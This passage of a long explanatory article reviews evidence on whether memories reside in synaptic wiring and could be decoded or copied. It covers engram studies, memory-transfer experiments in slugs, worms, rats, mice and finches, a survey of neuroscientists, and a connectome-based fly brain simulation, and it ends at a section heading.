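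But even with a perfect list of the cells that took part, a decoder could tell only that something frightening had probably happened. To find out which box the mouse feared, it would need to know what those cells respond to, perhaps by tracing their inputs back towards the eyes and nose through many intermediate regions. The fly that learned to avoid an odour is a much easier case, because its Kenyon cells are only a few connections away from odour channels that biologists have already identified. A decoder might therefore be able to identify the smell from a group of weakened synapses.

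### Other snapshots, other changes

A brain imaged by electron microscopy can't be examined again later, and studies at different times after learning disagree. *Long-Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment that used fluorescent markers to detect contacts between tagged cells. Two days after fear training, tagged CA3 and CA1 cells had stronger connections with each other, as Hebb would have predicted. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that an early phase like this may be followed by the pattern they saw at one week. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* (2026) cites evidence that cells which join the memory already have preferential connections before training, so a decoder who found such connections couldn't assume that learning had made them.

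Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, examined young and old mice 24 hours after training. Multisynaptic boutons were as common as in untrained mice but contacted fewer spines, the opposite of Uytiepo's one-week result. Martinez-Serra and colleagues propose that the brain first removes connections, which keeps the new memory specific, and adds them later as the memory becomes vaguer. This is possible, but the two studies measured different things. Martinez-Serra and colleagues averaged over all the boutons they examined, only 66 to 129 per mouse, and a change confined to the 9 percent of cells that Uytiepo labelled would hardly affect that average.

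Learning can also remove synapses. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* (2026) reports that in part of the mouse frontal cortex, fear training eliminates spines, and later training that the danger has passed grows new ones near the lost ones. A map made after the fear training would show no trace of the lost spines. Inhibitory synapses, which Uytiepo and colleagues left out, change as well. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) followed them in CA1 for two weeks and found that fear training rearranged those on the receiving branches while stabilising those near the start of the axon.

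The best way to identify a change is to measure the same circuit before and after learning. Daie, Aitken and colleagues did this in living mice in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), stimulating neurons with light and recording which others responded. The mice learned within minutes to raise the activity of one chosen neuron for a reward. Connectivity changed most among neurons that were active before each attempt began. The method measures how strongly neurons affect one another, but it doesn't identify the individual synapses responsible.

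*Profiling presynaptic scaffolds using split-GFP reconstitution reveals cell-type-specific spatial configurations* (2026) reports that pairing an odour with shock rearranged the signalling sites of flies' Kenyon cells 90 minutes later. The change was gone within a day, by which time the memory had also faded. Testing whether a fly's map contains its memory will therefore require training that produces a memory lasting until the fly is killed for the scan.

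### Possible stores outside the synapse

Abraham and colleagues accept that synaptic plasticity contributes to memory, but think it remains unproven that memories reside at synapses. One reason for doubt is that synapses are unstable. Most of their proteins have half-lives of two to five days, and one study found that spines in CA1 last only a week or two on average. Defenders of the synaptic account can reply that a pattern may persist while the cell replaces its molecules one at a time. Many different sets of synaptic strengths could also produce the same behaviour, so individual synapses might drift without memory loss. Such drift would not be a problem for copying, provided the map captures all the strengths at the same moment.

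The main alternatives place some of the memory elsewhere in the neuron or around it.

**Excitability.** Learning can change a neuron's firing threshold, which is set by its ion channels. Uytiepo and colleagues tested labelled CA1 cells with electrodes and found them harder to excite than their neighbours. Abraham and colleagues cite experiments on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that can learn the time between two stimuli. The results suggested that the cells themselves store the interval, since neither the excitatory nor the inhibitory circuits around them could account for it.

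**Gene regulation.** Cells attach small chemical groups called methyl groups to their DNA, which often silences the marked genes. These marks can persist for a long time because cells usually restore them when repairing their DNA. Drugs that block the enzymes that add them have disrupted well-established memories in rats and in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Some *Aplysia* memories seem to survive the loss of the synaptic growth that normally accompanies them. Glanzman's group has also reported transferring one simple form of learning between animals by injecting RNA.

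**The matrix around neurons.** A mesh of proteins and sugars, called a perineuronal net, surrounds some neurons and has holes where synapses make contact. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues include it among the candidates for storing memory, citing Roger Tsien's 2013 proposal that the pattern of holes could store very long-term memories.

According to Abraham and colleagues, the strongest objection to storage in the nucleus is that a neuron has thousands of synapses but only one nucleus. Learning often changes only some of those synapses, and no one has explained how marks on the DNA could record which ones. The same objection applies to excitability if it changes across the whole cell. Abraham and colleagues suggest that changes to whole cells may be enough for simple reflexes, while complex memories need changes at particular synapses. The objection doesn't apply to the matrix, because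 each hole in it is at a particular place on the cell.

Electron microscopy would miss much of this. Researchers can also embed tissue in a gel that swells in water, which spreads the tissue's molecules apart so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Fluorescent stains can then mark chosen molecules. The table gives a rough idea of what each method could show in principle.

| Possible store | Electron microscopy | Molecular staining in expanded tissue |
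|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes | Yes, if the tissue expands enough to trace the thinnest fibres |
| Synaptic strength | Indirectly, from size | More directly, by also measuring receptors |
| Excitability | No, apart from the effects of a cell's shape | Partly: the types and positions of ion channels, but not exactly how they behave |
| DNA methylation | No | The overall amount in a nucleus; finding the affected genes requires sequencing |
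| Perineuronal nets | Poorly with standard stains | Yes |

How much the gaps matter depends on what these features do. If DNA marks only help to maintain synaptic strengths, a frozen model could omit them and still have the memory, but if each neuron has its own learned excitability, the model needs that value too. The main threat to connectome copying would be a store of information that is absent from the synapses and that no stain can show. So far, there is only weak evidence that complex memories depend on such a store.

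### What neuroscientists think

*What is memory?* said in 2016 that there was "a clear consensus" that engrams are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran a survey to test whether this consensus existed. They invited researchers who had published on engrams or related subjects, and people listed in the programmes of Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. Replies came from 33 of the engram experts they reached (12.1 percent) and 279 of the conference group (7.3 percent), though some of these 312 people didn't finish the survey.

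So few people replied that the results may not represent the field. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on brain emulation had no special reason to take part.

Among respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength rather than molecular details. But only 45.6 percent thought it possible in principle to read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1 percent disagreed. The snapshot in the question included the brain's molecules, so it was far more detailed than any existing connectome.

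A person can consistently believe that synapses store memories and that no one could read those memories from a snapshot. Someone might find every altered synapse and still not know what those neurons' activity meant to the animal. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent of respondents chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A working copy could avoid part of this problem, because it would have to use the memory but no one would have to interpret it.

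The survey also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions by chemically fixing its structure and then storing it at low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few people held a view close to the median. The median was 30 percent among engram experts and 50 percent in the conference group, but the difference could be due to chance.

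Respondents gave a median 40 percent chance that an emulation would reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if researchers had its preserved brain and recordings only from other members of its species. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells. Many respondents evidently thought that recordings could supply something about the individual that a structural map would leave out.

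Respondents also gave the years by which they thought an emulation had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The median answers were:

| Species | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey set a high standard by defining an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. Even so, its date for a human emulation is much later than the Allen Institute's 2026 estimate of a few decades.

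## Attempts to move or write memories in living animals

If learning physically changes the brain, making the same change in an untrained animal should give it the knowledge without a lesson. Such experiments are rare, but they are the closest biologists have come to copying what one animal learned into another. Some researchers have injected animals with material from trained donors. Others have replayed a donor's brain activity, or used light to create a memory of something that never happened. Several of these experiments changed the recipients' behaviour. For connectome copying, it also matters how much specific content the recipients acquired, and whether it came from a copy of the donor's connections.

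### Early claims of chemical transfer

The psychologist James McConnell reported in 1962 that untrained flatworms could acquire a learned response by eating trained ones. Three years later, researchers trained some rats to go for food at a flash of light and others at a sound, then injected material from their brains into untrained rats. The injected rats supposedly knew which signal meant food. Saey recounts in *Claim of memory transfer made 50 years ago* that scientists from eight laboratories tried to repeat the transfer and reported in 1966 that they had failed.

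Processing a brain for injection destroys its synapses, so if the transfer results had been real, the memories would have had to be in molecules, as *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* points out. But careful replications kept failing, and most researchers abandoned the idea. Critics suspected that the early experimenters hadn't controlled for stress or arousal. Chemicals from a frightened animal's brain might make a recipient jumpier without transferring any memory.

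The design of the rat experiment could have ruled out general arousal as the explanation. One group of donors had learned to respond to a light and the other to a sound, and general arousal wouldn't make a rat respond to one rather than the other. But nobody else could reproduce the result.

### RNA from trained sea slugs

*RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues, 2018) revived the idea with a much simpler kind of learning. The sea slug *Aplysia* expels water through a tube called the siphon, and pulls the siphon in when something touches it. After a series of electric shocks to the tail, the slug keeps the siphon in for much longer. This general rise in reactivity is called sensitisation.

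The researchers gave slugs five bouts of shocks a day, 20 minutes apart, on two consecutive days. A day after the last session, 34 trained slugs kept their siphons withdrawn for an average of 56.4 seconds after a light touch, compared with 1.2 seconds for 31 untrained slugs. The researchers then removed the main clusters of neurons from both groups and extracted the RNA, a molecule that cells make from DNA and use to build proteins and regulate genes. They injected 70 micrograms of RNA, typically pooled from about four donors, into the body cavity of each recipient, a slug that had never been shocked.

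A day later, the seven slugs that received RNA from trained donors kept their siphons withdrawn for an average of 38.0 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the seven that received RNA from untrained donors. The person timing the reflex did not know which treatment each slug had received.

In a second experiment, seven slugs received the RNA and a drug that blocks DNA methylation, while three received the RNA and an inactive solution. The slugs given the drug withdrew their siphons for an average of 1.4 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for the others. The drug also prevents ordinary sensitisation, so the injected RNA seems to act through some of the same mechanisms as the shocks.

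The researchers also applied the RNA to neurons in a dish. After a day with RNA from trained slugs, sensory neurons fired 57 percent more spikes in response to a steady current. With RNA from untrained slugs they fired 36 percent fewer, which did not differ significantly from the result with no RNA. Motor neurons showed no such effect. Shocking live animals likewise makes their sensory neurons more excitable but not their motor neurons. On average, the RNA did not significantly strengthen synapses between sensory and motor neurons, although 5 of the 32 synapses treated with RNA from trained slugs strengthened by more than 150 percent, and none of the others did.

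Abraham and colleagues called this experiment the strongest challenge so far to the view that synapses store memories. But the groups were small, and Carney (2018), in *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*, stresses that the findings don't suggest that RNA encodes the memory. On this reading, the RNA only primes the recipient's neurons, which then change in ways that resemble the effects of shocks.

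Later work on the same animal fits this more modest interpretation. Training changes the activity of more than 5 percent of the slug's genes within a day, but Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues found that these changes fade before the memory does (*Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization*, 2026). Something else must therefore maintain the memory in its later stages, possibly DNA methylation, synapses or both.

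Even if the transfer was real, it involved very little content. Sensitising a slug only requires strengthening a reflex that every member of its species has, not storing a record of what happened to it or what to expect. A chemical could strengthen the reflex by making sensory neurons more excitable throughout the body, much as a stress hormone can make an animal jumpy.

To learn to avoid one odour and ignore another, a fly needs changes at some of its Kenyon cells' synapses but not others. A molecule spreading through the body would reach all of them. To transfer the memory, it would have to act only on the right synapses, in a brain whose odour channels connect differently from the donor's. A harder test of whether RNA can transfer memory would be to inject RNA from slugs that had learned to respond to one signal but not another. The 1965 rat experiment attempted a test of this kind.

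### Worms that pass on an aversion

Experiments on the worm *C. elegans* have moved a more specific response, avoidance of the disease-causing bacterium PA14. Worms are initially attracted to PA14 but learn to avoid it after 24 hours of exposure. Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton University reported that four generations of descendants also avoid it, without ever having encountered it. The group traced the effect to P11, a small RNA that the bacterium makes. Worms that ate harmless bacteria engineered to produce P11 also learned to avoid PA14, without becoming ill.

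In *The role of the Cer1 transposon in horizontal transfer of transgenerational memory*, Moore, Kaletsky and colleagues (2021) found that the aversion could also pass between unrelated worms. They ground up the grandchildren of trained worms and exposed untrained worms to the extract for 24 hours. The untrained worms then avoided PA14, as did their descendants for four generations. They were still attracted to two other species of bacteria, so the extract had not made them avoid bacteria in general. Extract from the fifth generation after training, which no longer avoided PA14, had no effect.

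A fraction of the extract containing virus-like particles about 90 nanometres across transferred the aversion, but RNA alone did not. The worms make these particles using Cer1, a stretch of their own DNA that resembles a virus. An enzyme that destroys exposed RNA did not stop the transfer, which suggests that the particles protect an RNA inside them.

A worm that receives this extract learns to avoid a particular bacterium, which is more specific than what a sensitised slug learns. But the RNA responsible, P11, came from the bacterium, and it works because it resembles part of one of the worm's own neuronal genes. Worms seem to have evolved to respond to this RNA as a warning. The experiments provide no evidence that the same route could transfer an arbitrary fact stored in a worm's synapses, such as the location of food.

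Even the inheritance of the aversion is disputed. Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, found the aversion in trained worms and often in their offspring, but not reliably in their grandchildren. They varied the temperature, the lighting and the source of the bacteria, including samples from Murphy's laboratory, but the results in grandchildren remained unreliable.

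Murphy's group replied that the Harvard team had mostly left out sodium azide, a chemical that paralyses worms at the first patch of bacteria they reach. Without it, an untrained worm can visit PA14, learn to dislike it and leave before anyone counts, so it appears to have avoided PA14 from the start. In *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance*, Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested untrained worms with and without azide. Leaving it out shifted the worms' average preference by about half a point on a scale from −1 (all at PA14) to 1 (all at the harmless bacteria). They also suggested that the Harvard team's bacteria may have made too little P11, because the amount made depends on how the bacteria grow.

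A third laboratory then used azide and found the aversion in both children and grandchildren, though more weakly than in the trained worms. Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025) reported this result from four rounds of experiments in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*. MacNeil (2025), in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, considers it an important validation but doubts that azide fully explains the conflicting results, because the Harvard team used it in a handful of tests and still saw no effect in grandchildren. Inheritance for two generations now looks likely under the right conditions. Akinosho and colleagues did not test the ground-up extract, so their work supports transfer between unrelated worms only indirectly.

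Two other groups have reported the transmission of learned associations between worms. Deshe, Eliezer and colleagues (2023), in *Inheritance of associative memories and acquired cellular changes in C. elegans*, taught worms to associate a pleasant odour with starvation, and the worms' offspring also avoided the odour. Bhar, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *Extracellular vesicles aid in the transfer of long-term associative memory*, paired an odour with heat, which made worms less attracted to it. Untrained worms also became less attracted to the odour after living on a plate that trained worms had just left. The effect was specific to the odour used in training. Plates used for training with the odour isoamyl alcohol left the next worms still attracted to another odour, diacetyl, but plates used for training with diacetyl made them less attracted to it.

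Leftover odour can't easily explain this, because plates where worms had experienced the heat and odour at separate times had no effect on worms placed there later. Plates from mutant worms that can't release vesicles, the tiny membrane packages that the researchers think carry the signal, also had no effect.

But the trained worms themselves lost the memory if the researchers moved them to a clean plate, even 12 hours after training. For many hours, the worms seem to have depended on something in their surroundings rather than on a lasting change in their neurons. The researchers identified three chemicals from the trained worms' plates that, when combined, briefly reduced attraction to isoamyl alcohol, but one is a synthetic weedkiller and another is mainly used to make dyes. Contamination or a mistaken identification seems more likely than the worms producing such chemicals. If other laboratories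 can repeat the transfer itself, it will be the best evidence yet that a chemical can carry the content of an association.

### Replaying a trained rat's brain activity

A donor's brain activity might carry more detail than its chemistry, since activity differs from cell to cell and moment to moment. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues tried to send this kind of signal from one rat to another.

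Their task tested short-term memory. A rat was shown a single lever, on the left or the right, and pressed it. The lever then disappeared, and the rat had to poke its nose into a device on the opposite wall. When both levers appeared, the rat had to press the one it had not pressed before to get water. The longer the delay between the two presses, the more mistakes the rats made.

Each rat had 32 fine wires in its hippocampus, half in area CA3 and half in CA1, which receives input from CA3. The researchers built a mathematical model that predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3. With it they could recognise "strong" firing patterns, which occurred at the first lever press on trials the rat went on to get right, and "weak" ones, which preceded mistakes.

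Six fully trained rats served as donors. The five recipients knew how to press the levers in order but had never had to wait more than the one to three seconds it took to cross the cage and poke the device. A donor and a recipient worked in separate cages at the same time, and the same lever appeared in both. When the donor's brain produced a strong pattern, a stimulator could deliver it to the recipient's CA1 as a train of small electrical pulses lasting up to three seconds. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds. For comparison, half of these delayed trials had no stimulation.

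Over 23 sessions, the recipients chose correctly significantly more often with stimulation than without it. The improvement appeared in all five rats and at every delay, although the recipients still did worse than fully trained animals. Deadwyler and colleagues concluded that they had transferred a memory code.

Another explanation is that the stimulation helped the recipients form their own memories. Each recipient had just pressed the lever it needed to remember, so it didn't need that information from the donor. It had also learned to choose the opposite lever. It lacked practice at holding the information for longer, and stimulation can help with that even without a donor. In earlier experiments, the same laboratory improved the performance of trained rats by stimulating them with patterns derived from their own brains.

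Stimulation didn't help the recipients when the researchers scrambled the patterns, delivered them three seconds late, or derived them from the recipients' own inexperienced brains. So the recipients seem to have benefited from something characteristic of a trained hippocampus, but this could have been a generally effective way of storing whatever the rat had just done. When the researchers paired one recipient with two donors in turn, the donors' patterns were very similar and improved its performance almost equally, as one would expect if the patterns contained little that was specific to each donor.

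Giving the recipient the pattern for the right lever while it presses the left one would distinguish between the two explanations. If the pattern carries the memory, the rat should later behave as though it had pressed the right lever, and make a predictable mistake. If the stimulation only improves storage, the rat should remember what it actually did, or perhaps become confused. The controls that Deadwyler and colleagues describe did not include this test.

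The memory in this experiment had to last only 16 seconds. CA1 responded more strongly to input from CA3 after sessions with stimulation, so the pulses probably changed some synapses. But the researchers had no record of which synapses differed between a donor and a recipient, and 16 wires in CA1 could not have set those synapses one by one.

### A link that carries one bit

Earlier in 2013, Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory had connected two rats more directly. The first rat, the encoder, saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever for water. Electrodes recorded activity in its motor cortex, which controls movement. A computer converted this activity into electrical pulses delivered to the motor cortex of a second rat, the decoder, which had two levers but no light. If the decoder chose correctly, the encoder received an extra reward. *When "I" becomes "We"* describes a version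 in which the signal travelled over the internet between a rat in North Carolina and one in Brazil.

The second rat, the decoder, pressed the correct lever 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In effect, the computer reduced the first rat's brain activity to a choice between two signals the decoder had already learned, a single pulse for one lever and a series of pulses for the other. After training with these signals alone, decoders chose correctly about 78 percent of the time. Scientific American's *Bringing on the Borg rats?* objects that the pulses could just as well have come from a computer, and that each experiment used only two to five rats per group.

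Information theory gives a rough measure of how much got through. If both levers are equally likely to be correct, and errors are equally common in both directions, a decoder that is right with probability *p* receives

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per trial

With *p* = 0.64, this comes to about 0.06 bits per trial, so it would take over 1,700 trials to send the 100 bits that Hinton attributes to a single sentence. Later links between human brains have sent instructions and answers to questions, but *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a 2021 review, found that they still relied on binary signals.

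An obvious improvement would be to send the recipient a signal it had never learned to interpret. *Bringing on the Borg rats?* suggests recording the brain activity of a rat that has learned to fear a place, then imposing that activity on an untrained rat to see whether it freezes there. A harder version would use the hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, to see whether a rat could find its way through a maze it had never entered. Researchers have since created memories without training, but they did so by choosing which neurons to activate, not by copying a pattern from a donor.

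### Writing a fear into a mouse

The first well-known example came from Tonegawa's group, which had already used light to make mice recall a frightening box. Ramirez and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while mice explored a harmless box, A. They then put the mice in a different box, B, and gave them foot shocks while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. Afterwards the mice froze in box A, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third box, C.

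The method created a false memory when the researchers targeted cells in the dentate gyrus, but not in the neighbouring area CA1. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* reports that 40 to 70 percent of CA1 neurons were tagged when a mouse explored a box, so the light may have activated too many cells at once to evoke the memory of a particular place. CA1 also seems to depend on the precise timing of spikes, which a flash of light can't reproduce.

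The same article describes an earlier attempt by Garner and colleagues, who used a drug to reactivate tagged cells throughout the front and middle of the brain for minutes or hours. Their mice froze only when the drug was active again and they were back in the box where they had received the shocks. The artificial activity had become part of the memory, so the mice needed it to recall the fear.

In Tonegawa's experiment, the mouse had to visit box A first so that the tag could mark the right cells. The researchers couldn't have made it fear a box it had never seen.

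In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Vetere, Tran and colleagues came closer to writing a memory from scratch. They used a part of the mouse brain where biologists already know what some of the signals mean. Sensory neurons with the same type of odour receptor send their fibres to the same small clusters in the brain, called glomeruli. The M72 glomerulus responds to acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom, but not to carvone, which smells of caraway.

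In their first experiment with light, the researchers stimulated M72 for about ten seconds at a time and shocked the mouse during the last second. After ten such pairings, the mice avoided real acetophenone, although they had never smelled it during training. The researchers then replaced the shock with light stimulation of one of two inputs to the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and aversion. Stimulating one input made the mice later avoid acetophenone, and stimulating the other made them seek it out. Mice did not form the memory when M72 and the input were stimulated at separate times, so the pairing was essential, as in ordinary learning.

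To check whether the artificial memory resembled a real one, Vetere and colleagues counted active cells in 18 brain regions during recall. The counts in mice with real and artificial memories were closely correlated (*r* = 0.77). But this proves little about the memory itself, because they found a similar correlation (*r* = 0.80) in mice that had received the odour or the light without punishment. The correlation may mostly reflect that some regions are always more active than others. Stronger evidence is that both kinds of memory depended on the basolateral amygdala.

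*Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* describes a later experiment by other researchers that supports the first half of the method. Adult mice developed a preference for acetophenone after the researchers paired light on a related glomerulus, M71, with a food reward. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no preference.

These mice acquired a specific association that the experimenters had chosen in advance, which neither the slugs nor Deadwyler's rats clearly did. But the method was more like teaching through an unusual sense organ than copying a file, because the experimenters didn't set the strength of any synapse. They supplied two signals at the same time, and the mouse's own plasticity changed the connections. The experimenters never had to find out which synapses held the result.

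### Giving a finch the rhythm of its song

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could implant part of such a memory with light. In young birds without a tutor, they used light pulses to activate the fibres that run from the brain area NIf to HVC, which controls the timing of song. Birds given short pulses developed songs with shorter elements than birds given long pulses.

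The light specified only how long the sounds should last, and the birds still had to develop the rest of the song through practice. When the researchers destroyed the NIf pathway after a bird had formed a memory of a song, the bird could still learn to imitate it. The memory was therefore probably stored beyond the synapses that the light had activated.

*An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* offers a possible mechanism. In its computer model, groups of NIf neurons repeatedly activate HVC while the synapses within HVC are still changing. HVC gradually forms a separate chain of neurons, which fire one after another, for each syllable of the tutor's song. If real birds work this way, the experimenters' pulses set the length of the chain, but changes in HVC's own synapses formed it, so two birds given identical pulses could end up with the same rhythm and quite different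 wiring.

### How much content got through

The table compares the experiments by how much content they demonstrated. An experiment that shows *n* different messages having *n* different effects demonstrates at most log₂ *n* bits, counting "no message" as one of the *n* if the experiment tested it. A method may be able to write more than an experiment has demonstrated. For example, light could presumably make a mouse fear any of a large number of odours, but Vetere and colleagues showed it for one.

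| Experiment | What the researchers moved or wrote | Content shown | Copied learned wiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat brain extract, 1965 | Which of two signals meant food | 1 bit claimed, but replications failed | No |
| Sea slug RNA | A stronger withdrawal reflex | 1 bit: sensitised or not | No |
| Worm extract | Avoidance of one bacterium | 1 bit: avoid it or not | No |
| Plates left by trained worms | Loss of interest in one of two odours | Up to 1.6 bits | No |
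| Donor and recipient rats | Firing patterns from the hippocampus | Between 0 and 1 bit per trial, as the recipient had seen the lever itself | No |
| Linked rats | A choice between two levers | About 0.06 bits per trial | No |
| False fear in mice | Fear of a box the mouse already knew | 1 bit: fear it or not | No |
| Artificial odour memory in mice | Attraction or aversion to one odour | Up to 1.6 bits | No |
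| Finch song | The length of song elements | About 1 bit: short or long | No |

No experiment in the table passes the last test, which requires researchers to measure the connections that training changed in one animal and reproduce them in another. In every case that worked, the result depended mostly on the recipient's own brain, which either changed its own synapses or responded to a signal it could already interpret.

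Saey's article quotes Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on memory in *Aplysia*, as saying that brain wiring is too intricate for anyone to replicate exactly. These experiments did not test his view. Replicating a donor's wiring in a living animal would mean adjusting a great many synapses one at a time, in a brain that lacks exact counterparts for many of the donor's cells. In software, a modeller can avoid that difficulty by building the recipient to match the donor's map cell by cell.

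## Simulations run from worm and fly wiring diagrams

A modeller can create one simulated neuron for each neuron in a map and give it the same connections as the original. Researchers have done this for the fly brain, and some of their models accurately predict how living flies respond to tastes, touches and moving images. But no map contains all the numbers needed to run a model. The modeller has to get the rest from other experiments, guesswork or training, so a lifelike result may depend little on the map.

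### From a table of synapses to a running model

To run a simulation from a connection matrix, a modeller also needs a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs over time. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the voltage drifts back to its resting level when the inputs stop. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets to its resting level.

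Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to 127,400 neurons from the map of an adult female fly's brain. Their model consists of two equations and an update step:

*T* · d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = *g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*₀)

*τ* · d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g*ᵢ

when neuron *j* fires, *g*ᵢ changes by *W* · *s*ⱼ · *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the input it is currently receiving, in millivolts. The first equation moves the voltage towards its resting level plus the input. The second makes the input fade away. The other symbols have these values:

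| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*ᵢⱼ | Number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i* | Different for each pair | The map |
| *s*ⱼ | Whether neuron *j* excites or inhibits | +1 or −1 | Software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter |
| *W* | Strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV | Fitted by the researchers |
| *V*₀ | Resting voltage | −52 mV | Earlier fly research |
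| – | Threshold for firing | −45 mV | Earlier fly research |
| *T* | Time the voltage takes to drift back | 20 ms | Earlier fly research |
| *τ* | Time an input takes to fade | 5 ms | Earlier fly research |
| – | Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms | Earlier fly research |
| – | Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms | Earlier fly research |

With these values, a single spike arriving through 10 synapses raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

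In the model, only the synapse counts differ from one pair of neurons to another. Every neuron has the same threshold, delay and time constants, although real neurons differ in shape and in which ion channels they have. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections, which the microscope images don't show, and neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can affect cells far from where they are released. All its neurons are silent until stimulated.

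Whether each connection excites or inhibits is also partly a guess. Shiu and colleagues treat neurons that release glutamate, about 24 percent of the total, as inhibitory, but in flies glutamate can also excite. When they made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. They treat neurons that release dopamine as ordinary excitatory cells, although in a living fly dopamine also changes the strength of synapses.

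### Taste and grooming in a simulated brain

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. They made its sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. They had set *W* so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. This guaranteed that MN9 would respond to sugar, but it didn't determine which other neurons would fire.

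Sugar on one side of the model's mouth activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. The response depends on the fly's actual wiring, since sugar activated MN9 in every run of the real network but in only one of 100 networks with randomly shuffled connection strengths.

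Some of the predictions were new. Biologists had thought that Ir94e neurons, a little-known group of taste neurons, attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop feeding on very strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons stopped it completely. The researchers found both effects when they used light to activate each group in living flies that were tasting sugar.

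The grooming circuit was a better test of whether the simulation adds anything to a list of connections. Touching a fly's antennae activates sensory neurons that trigger grooming. The model predicted that, of two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, only JO-CE would strongly activate a neuron called aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone might not predict this from the synapse counts alone, because both groups connect directly to aBN1, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled out the effect of JO-F, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in an animal.

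Most of the failures have identifiable causes. In flies, activating a neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, possibly because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model's prediction was also wrong for a neuron called Usnea, which seems to signal with a neuropeptide.

### What the accuracy figures measure

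Shiu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91 percent for their 2024 model, which had no body. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* says the model predicted motor behaviour at "95% accuracy". Futurism repeats that figure and wrongly describes it as a measure of how well the model predicted the behaviour of a simulated fly.

The 91 percent is the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. One large test covered 106 of the predictions. Researchers activated different types of neuron with light and noted whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, which is probably where the higher figure comes from.

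Only 14 of the 106 types of neuron tested made flies extend the proboscis, so a rule that always predicted "no" would have been right 87 percent of the time. More impressively, the model predicted that 11 types would cause extension and was right about 10 of them, though it missed the other four. Its accuracy on predictions outside this test was 84 percent.

These are good results for a model with one fitted number, but they count only correct predictions about particular neurons in two well-studied circuits. They don't measure how closely the model's activity matches a real fly's across the whole brain, and a model could score 91 percent while getting the timing of almost every spike wrong. Shiu and colleagues consider the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate.

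When they raised or lowered *W* by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, the model was still right 85 to 88 percent of the time. This suggests that the feeding and grooming circuits tolerate a fair amount of error, which matters for Hinton's argument that knowledge depends on the peculiarities of the hardware. But changing *W* scales every synapse by the same proportion. Learning an odour seems to depend on weakening some synapses relative to others, and that could tolerate much less error.

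### Training the numbers that the map leaves out

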